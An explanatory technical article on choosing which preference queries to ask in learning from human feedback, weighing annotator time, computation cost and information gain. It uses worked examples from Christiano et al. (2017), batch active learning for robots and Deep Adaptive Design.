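# Human time, computation and information as one budget in learning from human feedback

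## Annotator time, computation and information: the basic problem

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training machines on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success. A program can score a chess game or check a sum, but people have to judge whether an answer is helpful or a simulated robot's backflip is tidy, which most can do when they see one. Developers therefore show people samples of the machine's behaviour, record which ones they prefer, and train the machine to behave more like the preferred ones. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), played a large part in turning raw language models into usable assistants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently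 in 2011.

All of this takes people's time, and some questions waste it. A person who compares a good answer with gibberish teaches the system almost nothing. Developers can avoid such questions by using computation to run a selection rule, a procedure for choosing what to ask next. Letting the learner choose its questions this way is called active learning, and the usual baseline is random selection, which takes almost no computation. But computation also costs money, and a slow selection rule can leave people idle while it runs. Whether a selection rule is worth using therefore depends as much on prices and timing as on the questions it selects.

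### From a comparison to a policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements about chatbots. A person asks who the South African president is. One language model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. In this field, the person is called an annotator, the choice between the two answers is a query, and the recorded preference is a label. Labels are relative, and Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the other.

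People are inconsistent, so something statistical has to stand between their labels and any notion of quality. The standard choice is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward r, and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two responses have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being picked, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Adding a hundred points to every response would change none of these probabilities, so comparisons can show which responses score higher and by how much, but not their absolute scores.

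A reward model supplies such scores for responses that no annotator has seen. For language systems, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with a component that outputs a single number. They then adjust the parameters, w, until the Bradley–Terry probabilities fit the recorded labels as well as possible. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the response's features, and the fitting is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

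The last stage trains the policy, the model that produces the behaviour. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the reward model is only an estimate, too much optimization against its scores produces a policy that exploits its errors, so developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Some newer methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they still need the labels.

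### What an answer is worth

Before a query, many settings of w are compatible with the labels so far, some more plausible than others. Entropy, written H, measures that uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The information gain of a query is the amount by which its answer should reduce the entropy, on average over the answers the annotator might give:

I = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

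This is the mutual information between the answer and w. A choice between two responses yields at most one bit, and usually much less.

Computing this quantity directly is laborious. For every candidate query and every possible answer, the system would have to work out what it would then believe about w. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, got round the difficulty by turning the formula inside out. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the same number also equals

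I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

This version needs only the current beliefs and the entropies of two-way choices, so it applies the same selection criterion with far less computation.

The rearranged formula also separates two kinds of uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if w were known exactly, because annotators waver, misread and disagree with themselves. More labels can remove only the difference between the two terms.

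Suppose two reward models are equally plausible. For one query, the first model implies a 90% chance that the annotator will pick the left-hand response, and the second implies 10%. Before the annotator answers, both responses are equally likely to be picked, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the answer. Knowing the right model would reduce this to 0.47 bits, so the query is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information about which model is right. For another query, both models imply 50%. Its answer is just as unpredictable but provides no information about which model is right, since either answer fits both models equally well. A rule that selects queries only by how unpredictable their answers are cannot distinguish between the two. Houlsby and colleagues give this as the reason such rules can perform badly, repeatedly selecting the noisiest examples.

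Asking annotators to compare two responses also wastes a query when the winner is nearly certain. Liu and colleagues show that under the Bradley–Terry model the statistical weight of a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins, and grows with the square of the difference between the two responses' features. For the same difference in features, a comparison that one response has a 95% chance of winning carries about a fifth of the weight of an even match. A comparison of two identical responses has no weight, even though it is an even match, because their features do not differ. Good queries therefore compare responses that have clearly different features but that the current reward model scores about equally.

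Gaining more information about a person's preferences doesn't necessarily improve a system's behaviour. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it does not know. The robot can ask for ratings of a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, but it has only four moves, and walls block part of the grid. Only two routes could be best, and both pass the cherry while neither reaches the pear, so the ratings of those two foods can't affect the choice. A rule that tries to learn all the tastes equally well asks about all four foods, although asking about the apple and the corn is enough to pick the route.

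Lindner and colleagues' method looks for useful queries by finding the two plausible policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then selecting the query that gives the most information about that difference. It needs a supply of plausible policies to compare, which means solving the whole reinforcement learning problem for many guesses at the reward. They reduce this computation by updating the set of policies only at intervals and starting each time from the previous solutions. Houlsby and colleagues had met the same obstacle a decade earlier. They found that choosing queries by their effect on final decisions is closer to what one wants but generally takes much more computation.

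The same mismatch occurs in language-model training. In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert notes that developers fit reward models to predict annotators' choices, although they care about the final policy. A more accurate reward model can leave the policy no better. Information gain is a convenient common unit for comparing queries, but developers still need to test whether a selection rule that gains more information also improves the policy's behaviour.

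### One budget and a clock

With that warning attached, the problem fits on one line. Choose queries so as to maximise what is learned, subject to

(price of human time × human seconds) + (price of computation × machine seconds) ≤ B

and subject to a deadline. The formula counts machine seconds in total, over however many machines are running. The deadline and the annotator's patience depend on something else, the time that passes on the clock. Forty machines working for one second use as much computation as one machine working for forty seconds, and cost about the same, but an annotator who needs the result waits one second in the first case and forty in the second. If the annotator is on paid time, those seconds of waiting also enter the budget at the human price, which is normally the higher one.

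In an invented example, a careful selection rule chooses query A, and query B is picked at random. Each takes the annotator 10 seconds to answer. Query A yields 0.5 bits but takes one machine 40 seconds to choose, while query B yields 0.2 bits and takes no time to choose. The natural way to compare them is by information rate, here the bits gained per second of the annotator's session.

| Arrangement | Bits per second |
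|---|---|
| A, annotator waits during the choosing | 0.5 / 50 = 0.01 |
| B, no choosing | 0.2 / 10 = 0.02 |
| A, one machine choosing in the background | 0.5 / 40 = 0.0125 |
| A, four machines choosing in the background | 0.5 / 10 = 0.05 |
| One A and three B in every 40 seconds, one machine | 1.1 / 40 = 0.0275 |

If the annotator waits while A is chosen, A yields information at half the rate of the other question, despite carrying two and a half times as much. A comes out ahead only if choosing it takes less than 15 seconds. If the choosing happens in the background and a good question is always ready, A wins, 0.05 against 0.02. But a single machine takes 40 seconds to choose each such question, so an annotator who answers in 10 seconds will still spend most of the session waiting. Four machines would keep up. With only one, it makes sense to fill the gaps with random questions, which beats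 using only one kind of question as long as the questions do not provide overlapping information.

Money adds a second condition. Getting half a bit from query A takes 10 human seconds and 40 machine seconds, while getting it from B-type queries takes 25 human seconds. Once the waiting is eliminated, A is cheaper if a machine second costs less than three-eighths as much as a human second. This condition is easy to meet with a small model and a skilled annotator. It is harder to meet when the selection rule runs a very large model over thousands of candidates, because a machine second then means a second on a whole cluster. None of these figures comes from a real system, but engineers can measure how long it takes to choose and answer queries, then make the same comparison.

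The drawback of choosing queries in the background is staleness. While the annotator answers one query, the machine prepares the next using a model that lacks the latest answer, so a query that looked worth 0.5 bits may be partly redundant when it arrives. Haertel, Felt and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Active Learning*, studied a scheme for language annotation in which every unlabelled example always has a score ready, so the annotator never waits, and the machine updates the scores in parallel as labels come in. They expect the benefit elsewhere to depend on the relative times for annotating, training and scoring, as it does in the table. Agarwal, Bottou and colleagues (2013), in *Para-active learning*, found that picking examples with a slightly outdated model did not hurt the result in their setting. In the invented example, staleness would have to destroy more than half of A's information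 before B caught up.

### Christiano and colleagues, 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made learning from human feedback practical for modern neural networks. Its simulated robots and Atari-playing agents learned without seeing any score. Three processes ran at once, and none had to wait for the others: the policy acted and learned from the current reward model, annotators compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, and the reward model learned from the growing set of labels. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this key to making the method practical, since the policy can keep learning while the annotator is away.

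The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the annotators, mostly contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm, answered in three to five seconds on average. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With 700 labels, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as they did with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. The Atari games took 5,500 labels, and the results were more mixed. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, using 900 queries in under an hour. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's post about the work, reports that the person gave under 1,000 bits of feedback while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience, simulated much faster than real time.

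Even "under 1,000 bits" is an upper bound, because it counts each label as a full bit. In building their reward model, Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so each label would have at least a 5% chance of error and each comparison could yield at most about 0.71 bits.

Their selection rule took little computation. They trained three reward predictors on different random samples of the labels, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. Disagreement among separately trained predictors is a rough measure of the uncertainty that labels can remove. They then compared the rule with random selection on the robot tasks and the Atari games, and reported that choosing by disagreement made performance worse in some of the tasks.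 They call the rule a crude approximation and say it would be better to choose pairs by the expected value of the information.

Annotator noise cannot explain the failure, because the researchers took the labels for these tests from the true score, which has no noise. Part of the reason may be that three predictors are a small sample of the plausible reward models. The example of the food-collecting robot suggests that the predictors may also have disagreed about behaviour that had no bearing on the best policy. Some of the differences could be luck, since each curve averages only three to five runs and reinforcement learning runs vary a lot. Whatever the cause, the result shows that random selection is a serious competitor, and any later selection rule has to beat it on the task at hand.

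The timing of the labels also mattered. Collecting them all at the beginning of training gave poor results, because the reward model had learned only from the behaviour of an untrained policy and misjudged what the policy did later. In Pong, the video version of table tennis, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so rallies went on indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to be collected throughout training. In their main experiments they collected labels quickly at first and then more and more slowly, though the contractors did not always keep to this schedule. The paper gives their uneven pace as one possible reason why human labels on Atari games often did only as well as 40% fewer labels taken from the true score.

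Choosing the clip length was a decision about information rates, although the paper does not use the term. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. When clips were very short, annotators spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Past a certain length, judging time grew steadily with the length of the clip. The researchers looked for the shortest clip length at which this steady growth had begun. They preferred comparisons to numerical ratings for a similar reason, having found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

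A footnote in the paper gives the costs for one Atari game. A day on a rented machine cost about $25, and five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns, and the budget formula shows why. Halving the labels would have saved $18, but a selection rule that doubled the computation to do so would have added $25.

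### How developers buy preference data today

The prices in that footnote are for simple video games and unskilled judgement. For language models, laboratories now buy data by contract, usually from specialised companies that recruit and manage annotators. Lambert, who has worked on buying such data, puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, typically delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. In the 2026 lecture, he gives the same figure for a typical contract and cautions that larger ones vary substantially. Both accounts come from one practitioner, and independent figures are hard to find because, as Lambert says, this is one of the most opaque parts of the whole process.

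Buyer and seller spend the first weeks calibrating instructions, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the data for poor quality then than later. By the fourth or fifth week, the team hopes to see the data improving its model. Some teams never reach that point, and in the last weeks they are still paying for comparisons between outputs of a model they do not trust. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data is probably never used in a final model.

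This timetable changes which part of the budget limits the buyer. A delay of 40 seconds was decisive in the invented example, but between weekly deliveries a selection rule could run for a day without keeping any annotator waiting. The main limit is now the number of chances to react to the answers. An update round is one cycle of choosing queries, collecting answers and updating the model. A six-week contract with weekly batches allows about six rounds, and the first few are partly used for calibration. Meta's Llama 2, which Lambert mentions as an example of the staged approach, had 14 stages of data collection. Within a round, the developers must choose thousands of queries together, before they know any of the answers.

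Labels also go stale on a larger scale, because preference data works best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, and the model keeps changing. A team that decides it wants its labels a month later cannot simply postpone, because suppliers schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead, much as laboratories schedule their computing clusters. Teams must book annotators in high-demand fields such as mathematics and programming weeks in advance.

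*The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' own tally of advertised pay, put the median for mathematics and science work open to US residents at $90 an hour on 4 December 2026. At that rate, a $500,000 contract would buy about 5,500 hours if all the money went to annotators, which it would not. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, gives top advertised rates of $120 for software engineers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $400 for civil rights attorneys. These rates are for training work in general, and comparing two answers is only part of that work.

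*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang) estimates that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of the computation for training that year's leading models. The true ratio is probably lower, perhaps much lower, because the paper compares the major labelling companies' estimated revenues, from all customers and for every kind of data, with the cost of only the final training runs of a handful of models. It leaves out earlier experiments and the cost of building the data centres. Human labour is still plainly a major expense. An expert such as a lawyer can cost $400 an hour, about 55 times the minimum wage in the 2017 footnote. Ten seconds of judgement cost two cents at that minimum wage and $1.11 at the lawyer's rate, and making the lawyer wait 40 seconds for a better question costs another $4.44.

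## Robot preferences: one question at a time or ten at once

A 40-second wait between questions is realistic. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) found that a careful selection rule took between 36 and 146 seconds to produce each query on simulated robots. Participants in an earlier study of this kind had raised concerns about the speed. The researchers therefore chose ten queries at once, which cut the average wait to between three and four seconds per query, but they had to choose all ten before seeing any of the answers.

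### How the robot picks one question

The person in these experiments compares two trajectories, short sequences of states and actions. A few numbers, called features, summarise each trajectory. In the driving task they are the car's distance from the closest lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from another car. The reward model is the simplest kind, a weighted sum of the features:

R = w · φ

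Here φ is the list of features and w is the list of weights the person places on them. Someone who hates near misses puts a large weight on distance from the other car.

For given weights, the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the two trajectories' features, ψ = φ(A) − φ(B).

No formula describes the robot's belief about w after several answers, so the robot represents it by 1,000 sampled values. It draws them with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which takes a random walk through the possible weights. At each step, the algorithm proposes a nearby set of weights. It moves there if the new weights are more plausible given the answers so far, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new plausibility to the old. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to how plausible that region is. The algorithm is adaptive because it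 adjusts its steps to the shape of the distribution it has found so far.

With these samples, the information gain of any query is an average over 1,000 values. The one-at-a-time method searches for the query with the highest gain by adjusting the starting state and every action in both trajectories. In Tosser, where a robot throws a capsule towards one of two baskets, there are eight action values to adjust. In Fetch, where a robot arm has seven controls and each trajectory lasts 19 time steps, there are 266, and the search could not produce queries in a reasonable time. The method repeats the sampling and the search after every answer.

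### Why the ten best questions make a poor batch

If a robot scores a large number of queries and asks the ten with the highest information gain, those ten may be nearly identical, because a small change to a trajectory barely changes the score.

In the earlier example of two equally plausible reward models, the best query gave 0.53 bits. Asking it twice gives 0.74 bits in total, so the second copy adds only 0.21 bits. The repeat helps only because the annotator is inconsistent and a second answer averages out some of the noise. If the annotator never made mistakes, the second copy would add nothing.

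The robot should maximise the information gain of all ten answers taken together. Doing this exactly would take far too much computation, because even a shortlist of 200 queries gives about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ possible batches of ten.

Biyik and colleagues' main approximation uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets of items that favours varied sets. It starts from a table, L, with one entry for each pair of queries on the shortlist:

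L_ij = q_i × S_ij × q_j

The q's are the information gains of the two queries. S is their similarity, which equals 1 when the two queries have the same ψ and falls towards 0 as their ψ's move apart. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to it. For a batch of two, the determinant is

q₁² q₂² (1 − S₁₂²)

This grows with the information gain of each query and drops to zero if the two are identical.

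Suppose query A yields 0.50 bits, B 0.48 and C 0.35. A and B have a similarity of 0.95, while A and C have a similarity of 0.10. The determinant is 0.0056 for A with B and 0.0303 for A with C, so the determinantal rule pairs A with C. A rule based only on information gain would pair A with B. Raising the q's to a higher power would shift the balance back towards informativeness, but Biyik and colleagues left the power at one.

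The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 samples of w from the current belief.
2. Compute the information gain of every query in a pool of 500,000, which the researchers generated beforehand from random actions, and keep the best 200.
3. Fill in the table L for those 200.
4. Put the most informative query in the batch.
5. Add whichever remaining query gives the batch the largest determinant, and repeat until there are ten.
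6. Ask all ten, update the belief with the answers, and go back to the beginning.

Adding queries greedily like this does not always find the most probable batch. The researchers also devised a slower procedure with a better guarantee, but it took too much computation for large batches, so they used the greedy one in their experiments. As written, the similarity measure can also treat a repeated question as a very different one, because showing the same two trajectories in the opposite order reverses the sign of ψ.

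Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had already proposed a simpler rule called successive elimination. Starting with the 200 shortlisted queries, it repeatedly finds the two most alike and discards the less informative one, until ten are left.

### Results per query and per minute

Besides Fetch, Tosser and the driving task, the 2024 experiments included Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land, and a simulated swimmer. For each task, the researchers generated 100 random sets of true weights and, for each set, simulated a user who always answered correctly. Each method used 60 queries in six batches, or 90 in nine batches for Lunar Lander, which has more features. The main measure was alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

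Of the batch methods, the determinantal method learned fastest in four of the five tasks, and successive elimination learned fastest in the other, Lunar Lander. Choosing the ten highest-scoring questions came last in the researchers' overall ranking, so redundancy is a problem in practice as well as in theory.

In Lunar Lander and Tosser, one-at-a-time selection did worse than the determinantal method, although it would be expected to learn more per query than any batch method because each question takes account of every earlier answer. Biyik and colleagues attribute this to the search, which adjusts the actions continuously and failed to find good queries in these two tasks. The batch methods avoided the problem by picking from the fixed pool. The researchers acknowledge that this difference in the queries searched could also be seen as biasing the computation times.

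Bıyık and Sadigh had run a cleaner test in 2018 on an artificial system whose actions are the features, which makes the search easy. In that test, one-at-a-time selection learned more per query than every batch method. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) reports that its lead over successive elimination, one of the batch methods, was statistically significant, though the test had only ten runs. Bıyık and colleagues accept that one-at-a-time selection would also learn more per query if it used the same pool, but they say rescoring the whole pool after every answer would be too slow.

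In the paper's Tosser timings, selecting the ten highest-scoring queries from the pool took about 2.9 seconds per query, or 29 seconds per batch. Most of that time must go to sampling and scoring, which finding the single best query would also require. The timings therefore suggest that selecting one query at a time from the pool would take roughly 29 seconds per query, compared with 46 for the continuous search.

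In a plot of learning against time for the first four minutes, the determinantal method was clearly ahead of both one-at-a-time and random selection. But simulated users answer instantly, so the plot counts only computation time. In Tosser, four minutes of computation produces about five queries one at a time and about 70 in batches. Real people need time to answer whichever method is used, which narrows the gap.

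### Ten minutes of Tosser

Suppose a person takes 10 seconds to answer each question. With the continuous search, they also wait 46.2 seconds for each question, so they give about 11 answers in ten minutes. With batches of ten, they wait 33 seconds and then answer ten questions in a row. That averages 13.3 seconds per answer, or about 45 answers in ten minutes.

| Method | Seconds per answer | Answers in ten minutes |
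|---|---|---|
| One at a time, continuous search | 56.2 | 11 |
| One at a time, from the pool (estimate) | 39 | 15 |
| Batches of 5 (estimate) | 16.6 | 36 |
| Batches of 10 | 13.3 | 45 |
| Batches of 20 (estimate) | 11.7 | 51 |

The estimates for batches of 5 and 20 assume that preparing a batch takes 33 seconds whatever its size.

To keep up with batches of ten, each answer from the continuous search would have to be 4.2 times as informative as a batch answer. A comparison can't yield more than one bit, so this is impossible if the batch answers average more than 0.24 bits. With one-at-a-time selection from the pool, each answer would have to be about 2.9 times as informative.

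Even the lower ratio looks hard to reach. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that, in a different simulated robot system, reaching a 10% error in predicting preferences took 958 random queries, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by the best rule in the comparison. Careful selection therefore reduced the number of queries by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 compared with random selection. A good batch should do better than random selection, so its disadvantage against one-at-a-time selection should be smaller than these factors.

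The required ratio depends on how long the person takes to judge each query. If each judgment took ten minutes instead of ten seconds, the ratio would fall from 4.2 to 1.07, and the better questions would probably be worth the wait. The ratio also depends on the code and the hardware. In the 2018 experiments, one-at-a-time selection in Tosser took 149 seconds per query. Finally, it depends on whether annotators are paid while they wait. Haertel and colleagues recommend calculating the cost both ways, with and without pay for waiting time. If waiting costs nothing, one-at-a-time selection needs only a slight advantage per answer.

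The table also shows why very large batches are of little use. Asking ten queries at a time instead of one removes most of the waiting, so going from ten to 20 adds only about six answers in ten minutes. With 20, the robot also chooses more of its questions without knowing the answers to the others. When Biyik and colleagues varied the batch size in the driving task, larger batches took less time per query, but the robot learned less from each one.

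Theory gives only a weak limit on how much less each question teaches when asked in a batch. Bıyık's thesis proves a worst-case guarantee for both the determinantal method and successive elimination, but with an older selection criterion, volume removal, which measures how much of the belief about w an answer rules out. For batches of ten, the guarantee allows ten times as many queries as for single questions, because the proof assumes that nine of the ten add nothing. Needing that many more queries would more than cancel the time saved in Tosser. The case for batches therefore depends on the experiments, where the other nine questions were clearly useful.

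Batches also help when several people share the same preferences, because ten people can answer a batch of ten queries at once, while one-at-a-time selection would leave nine of them with nothing to do. Slow labelling can make batches necessary even when computation is fast, which is why *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses batches of 50 on a dataset of chatbot comparisons.

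### The study with ten people

Biyik and colleagues also recruited ten people, aged 18 to 53, who each answered 150 queries in the driving task and 150 in Tosser. Successive elimination with volume removal selected these queries in batches of ten, so the study did not test the determinantal method.

About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, and about 100 for reasonable behaviour in Tosser, though the researchers judged both by eye. At 10 seconds per answer, 70 answers would take about 15 minutes in batches and 54 minutes one at a time, although asking one at a time might require fewer answers.

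Most people wanted similar things from the car, with two exceptions. One person preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. In Tosser, where people could choose their own target, the method learned that some preferred the near basket and others the far one. Some were unsure how to compare throws that landed between the baskets, so the robot's estimates of their weights were less certain.

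The study shows that batches can work with real people, who answer inconsistently, but it can't show that batches save them time, because no participant answered questions chosen one at a time or at random.

### Growing batches and background computation

A fixed batch size is probably wasteful. The first few answers change the robot's belief the most, so the robot loses the most by choosing its next questions without them. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and increasing the size, but leave the details to future research. For example, batches of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 29 would collect 60 answers in six rounds, the same number as with batches of ten. The robot would update its belief four times within the first 15 answers instead of once, but would have to choose the last 29 questions together. Haertel and colleagues recommend the same pattern because retraining is quick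 with few labels and slow with many.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies even less frequent updates in a theoretical setting. Over T rounds, the average batch size is of order T/log T, so the number of updates grows only about as fast as log T.

The other remedy is to compute while the person is answering. Haertel and colleagues measured how stale each query's score was by counting the labels that had arrived since the scoring model was trained. In an ordinary batch of ten, staleness rises from zero for the first query to nine for the last and averages 4.5. In their parallel system, which retrains and rescores while the annotator works, staleness averaged 1.10 and never exceeded four.

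They tested this on labelling the words in *Wall Street Journal* sentences as nouns, verbs and so on, using a formula to simulate how long annotators would take. With waiting counted as paid time, the parallel system reached 95% accuracy at 40% lower cost than a system that retrained and rescored everything between questions. Its advantage over ordinary batches of a well-chosen size was only 2%, so most of the saving came from not making the annotator wait after every question, which batches also avoid. In practice, the parallel system helps because nobody has to guess the right batch size in advance, and a project with live annotators gets only one chance to do so.

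Background computation might help more in Tosser. If ranking the pool takes 29 seconds, a person can answer about three questions during that time. The robot could keep asking questions from the latest finished ranking, which would be between three and six answers out of date. On average, that is about as out of date as a batch of ten. Without waiting, though, the person could give 60 answers in ten minutes instead of 45. The robot would still need a rule to avoid choosing similar questions from the same ranking.

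No experiment here tests that arrangement on robots, and the word-labelling results may not carry over. Haertel and colleagues found that old scores did the most harm early on, when each new label still changed the model substantially. Their system labelled thousands of sentences, but a robot session may end after 60 answers, still within that early period.

Faster computation would make all these compromises less necessary. Some recent robot research, such as *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), still chooses each query separately by information gain. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose queries this way with a neural-network reward model. They track uncertainty in only 200 dimensions and update the belief from the latest answer alone, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for revising an estimate as measurements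 arrive. The other methods they compared retrain on all the answers so far. Over 60 queries, the filter ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and more than 40 times as fast as a method that sampled the network's last layer by a random walk.

The filter also matched or beat the alternatives at predicting preferences, in tests that mostly used simulated answers. But when Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the active methods performed similarly. They say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models as large as those used with language models.

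## Choosing questions with a policy trained in advance

Batches shorten the wait between questions, but the robot then has to choose some of its questions without the latest answers. Another solution is to do the slow computation before the session starts. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy, a neural network that takes the questions and answers so far and outputs the next question within milliseconds. Training requires a lot of computation, but the same network can then question any number of people, and each question still depends on all of that person's earlier answers.

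### Twenty questions about money

Psychologists measure impatience by asking people to choose between, say, £90 today and £100 in a month. Foster and colleagues tested their method, known as DAD, on sessions of 20 such questions. For each question the network picks the amount on offer today, R, and the delay in days, D, before the person would receive £100. The model of how people answer assumes that the delayed £100 is worth

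V = 100 / (1 + kD)

where k measures the person's impatience. At k = 0.014, the middle of the assumed range, £100 in 70 days is worth about £50 today. People usually choose the option they value more, but they waver when R and V are close. A second number, α, sets how close the values must be for that to happen. The purpose of the session is to learn k and α.

Badapted, an existing program for this kind of question, updates its estimates and searches for the next question after every answer, as the one-at-a-time method for robots does.

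In DAD's network, an encoder turns each question and its answer into a list of 16 numbers. The network adds these lists, and an emitter turns the total into the next R and D. Adding the lists makes the order of the answers irrelevant, which is correct under the assumed model because the same answers in a different order support the same beliefs. Adding them also lets one small network, with about 145,000 adjustable parameters, handle sessions of different lengths.

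### Training on whole sessions

Badapted looks one question ahead. Foster and colleagues instead trained the network to maximise the information gain of the whole session:

I = H(θ) − E[H(θ | all 20 answers)]

Here θ stands for k and α together. This total equals the sum of the expected gains from the individual questions, so training doesn't require computing what the system would believe partway through the questions.

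Maximising the total gain can lead to different choices from maximising each gain separately. Foster and colleagues illustrate this with cutting a line into three pieces as evenly as possible. Someone who thinks only about the first cut makes it in the middle, and the second cut then leaves pieces of a half, a quarter and a quarter. Planning both cuts together puts them at one third and two thirds.

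The total gain can also be written as

I = E[log p(answers | θ) − log p(answers)]

The first term is easy to compute, since the model gives the probability of each answer for a person with known k and α. The second is the probability of the same answers averaged over everyone the model allows, which has no simple formula.

Foster and colleagues estimate it by comparison. They draw one simulated person, θ₀, and let the network question that person for a whole session. They then draw L other simulated people, called contrast samples, and calculate how likely each would have been to give the same answers to the same questions. The session's score is

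log [ p(answers | θ₀) / average of p(answers | θ) over all L + 1 people ]

Suppose the person questioned had a 20% chance of giving the recorded answers, and three contrast samples had chances of 4%, 1% and zero. The average of all four is 6.25%, and 20% is 3.2 times that, so the score is log₂ 3.2, or 1.68 bits. A session scores higher when the contrast samples would have been less likely to give the same answers.

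On average, this score never exceeds the true information gain, so raising it raises a lower bound on that gain. The score also can't exceed log(L + 1), because the average includes the person questioned and so can't fall below 1/(L + 1) of that person's own probability. With three contrast samples, the maximum is two bits. Foster and colleagues used 500 in training, which gives a maximum of about nine bits, so a session that revealed 12 bits would score no more than about nine. The gap between the bound and the true gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/L. Adding contrast samples slows training but doesn't slow the finished network.

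Training took 100,000 steps of 500 simulated sessions each, for a total of 50 million sessions and a billion simulated answers. With the contrast samples, it required computing about 500 billion answer probabilities. It ran on a single graphics card, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti.

### Costs and results

Foster and colleagues measured information in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The table converts their results to bits and gives a range when their lower and upper bounds differ noticeably.

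| Method | Bits from 20 answers | Seconds spent choosing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list written by a psychologist | 2.7 | none |
| Fixed list optimised in advance | 3.6 | none |
| Simple adaptive rule from psychology | 5.1 | 0.09 |
| Badapted | 6.4–6.5 | 25.3 |
| DAD | 7.2–7.4 | 0.09 |

DAD takes about 5 milliseconds per question and Badapted about 1.3 seconds. People would hardly mind the longer pause, so DAD's more useful advantage is that it gained 11–15% more information. That margin may be partly luck in training. In *Step-DAD*, Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of network again for 100,000 steps, and it gained 6.9 bits, still more than Badapted but by a smaller margin.

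Foster and colleagues suggest two reasons why the trained network can beat Badapted with almost no computation during the session: Badapted only approximately updates its probabilities after each answer, and it doesn't plan ahead. They tested the effect of planning ahead separately in a small problem with two measurements of a signal from a hidden source on a line. They could compute the best one-step choices exactly in this problem, and the trained network still gained more information. Its first measurement was off-centre, which was worse on its own but allowed a better second one. Nobody has separated the two effects for the money questions.

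The number of sessions needed to make up for the training depends on how long the training took, which Foster and colleagues do not report. Suppose it took ten hours, or about a third of a second per step. Each session saves 25.2 seconds of computation, so the machine time saved matches the time used in training after about 1,430 sessions. This counts every machine second equally, although the training ran on a faster machine. But people also wait during those 25 seconds. At the 2017 prices in Christiano and colleagues' footnote, ten hours on a rented machine cost about $10, and 25 seconds of a person's time at the minimum wage cost five cents, so the saved waiting time alone covers the cost of training after about 200 sessions. For experts paid $90 an hour, 17 sessions are enough. All three session counts double if training takes twice as long.

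On harder problems, the time saved exceeds the training time after fewer sessions. In a larger source-finding task, with two hidden sources and 30 measurements, a step-by-step method took almost two and a half hours to choose where to measure, while DAD took a twentieth of a second. Even with ten hours of training, DAD would use less machine time overall by the fifth session.

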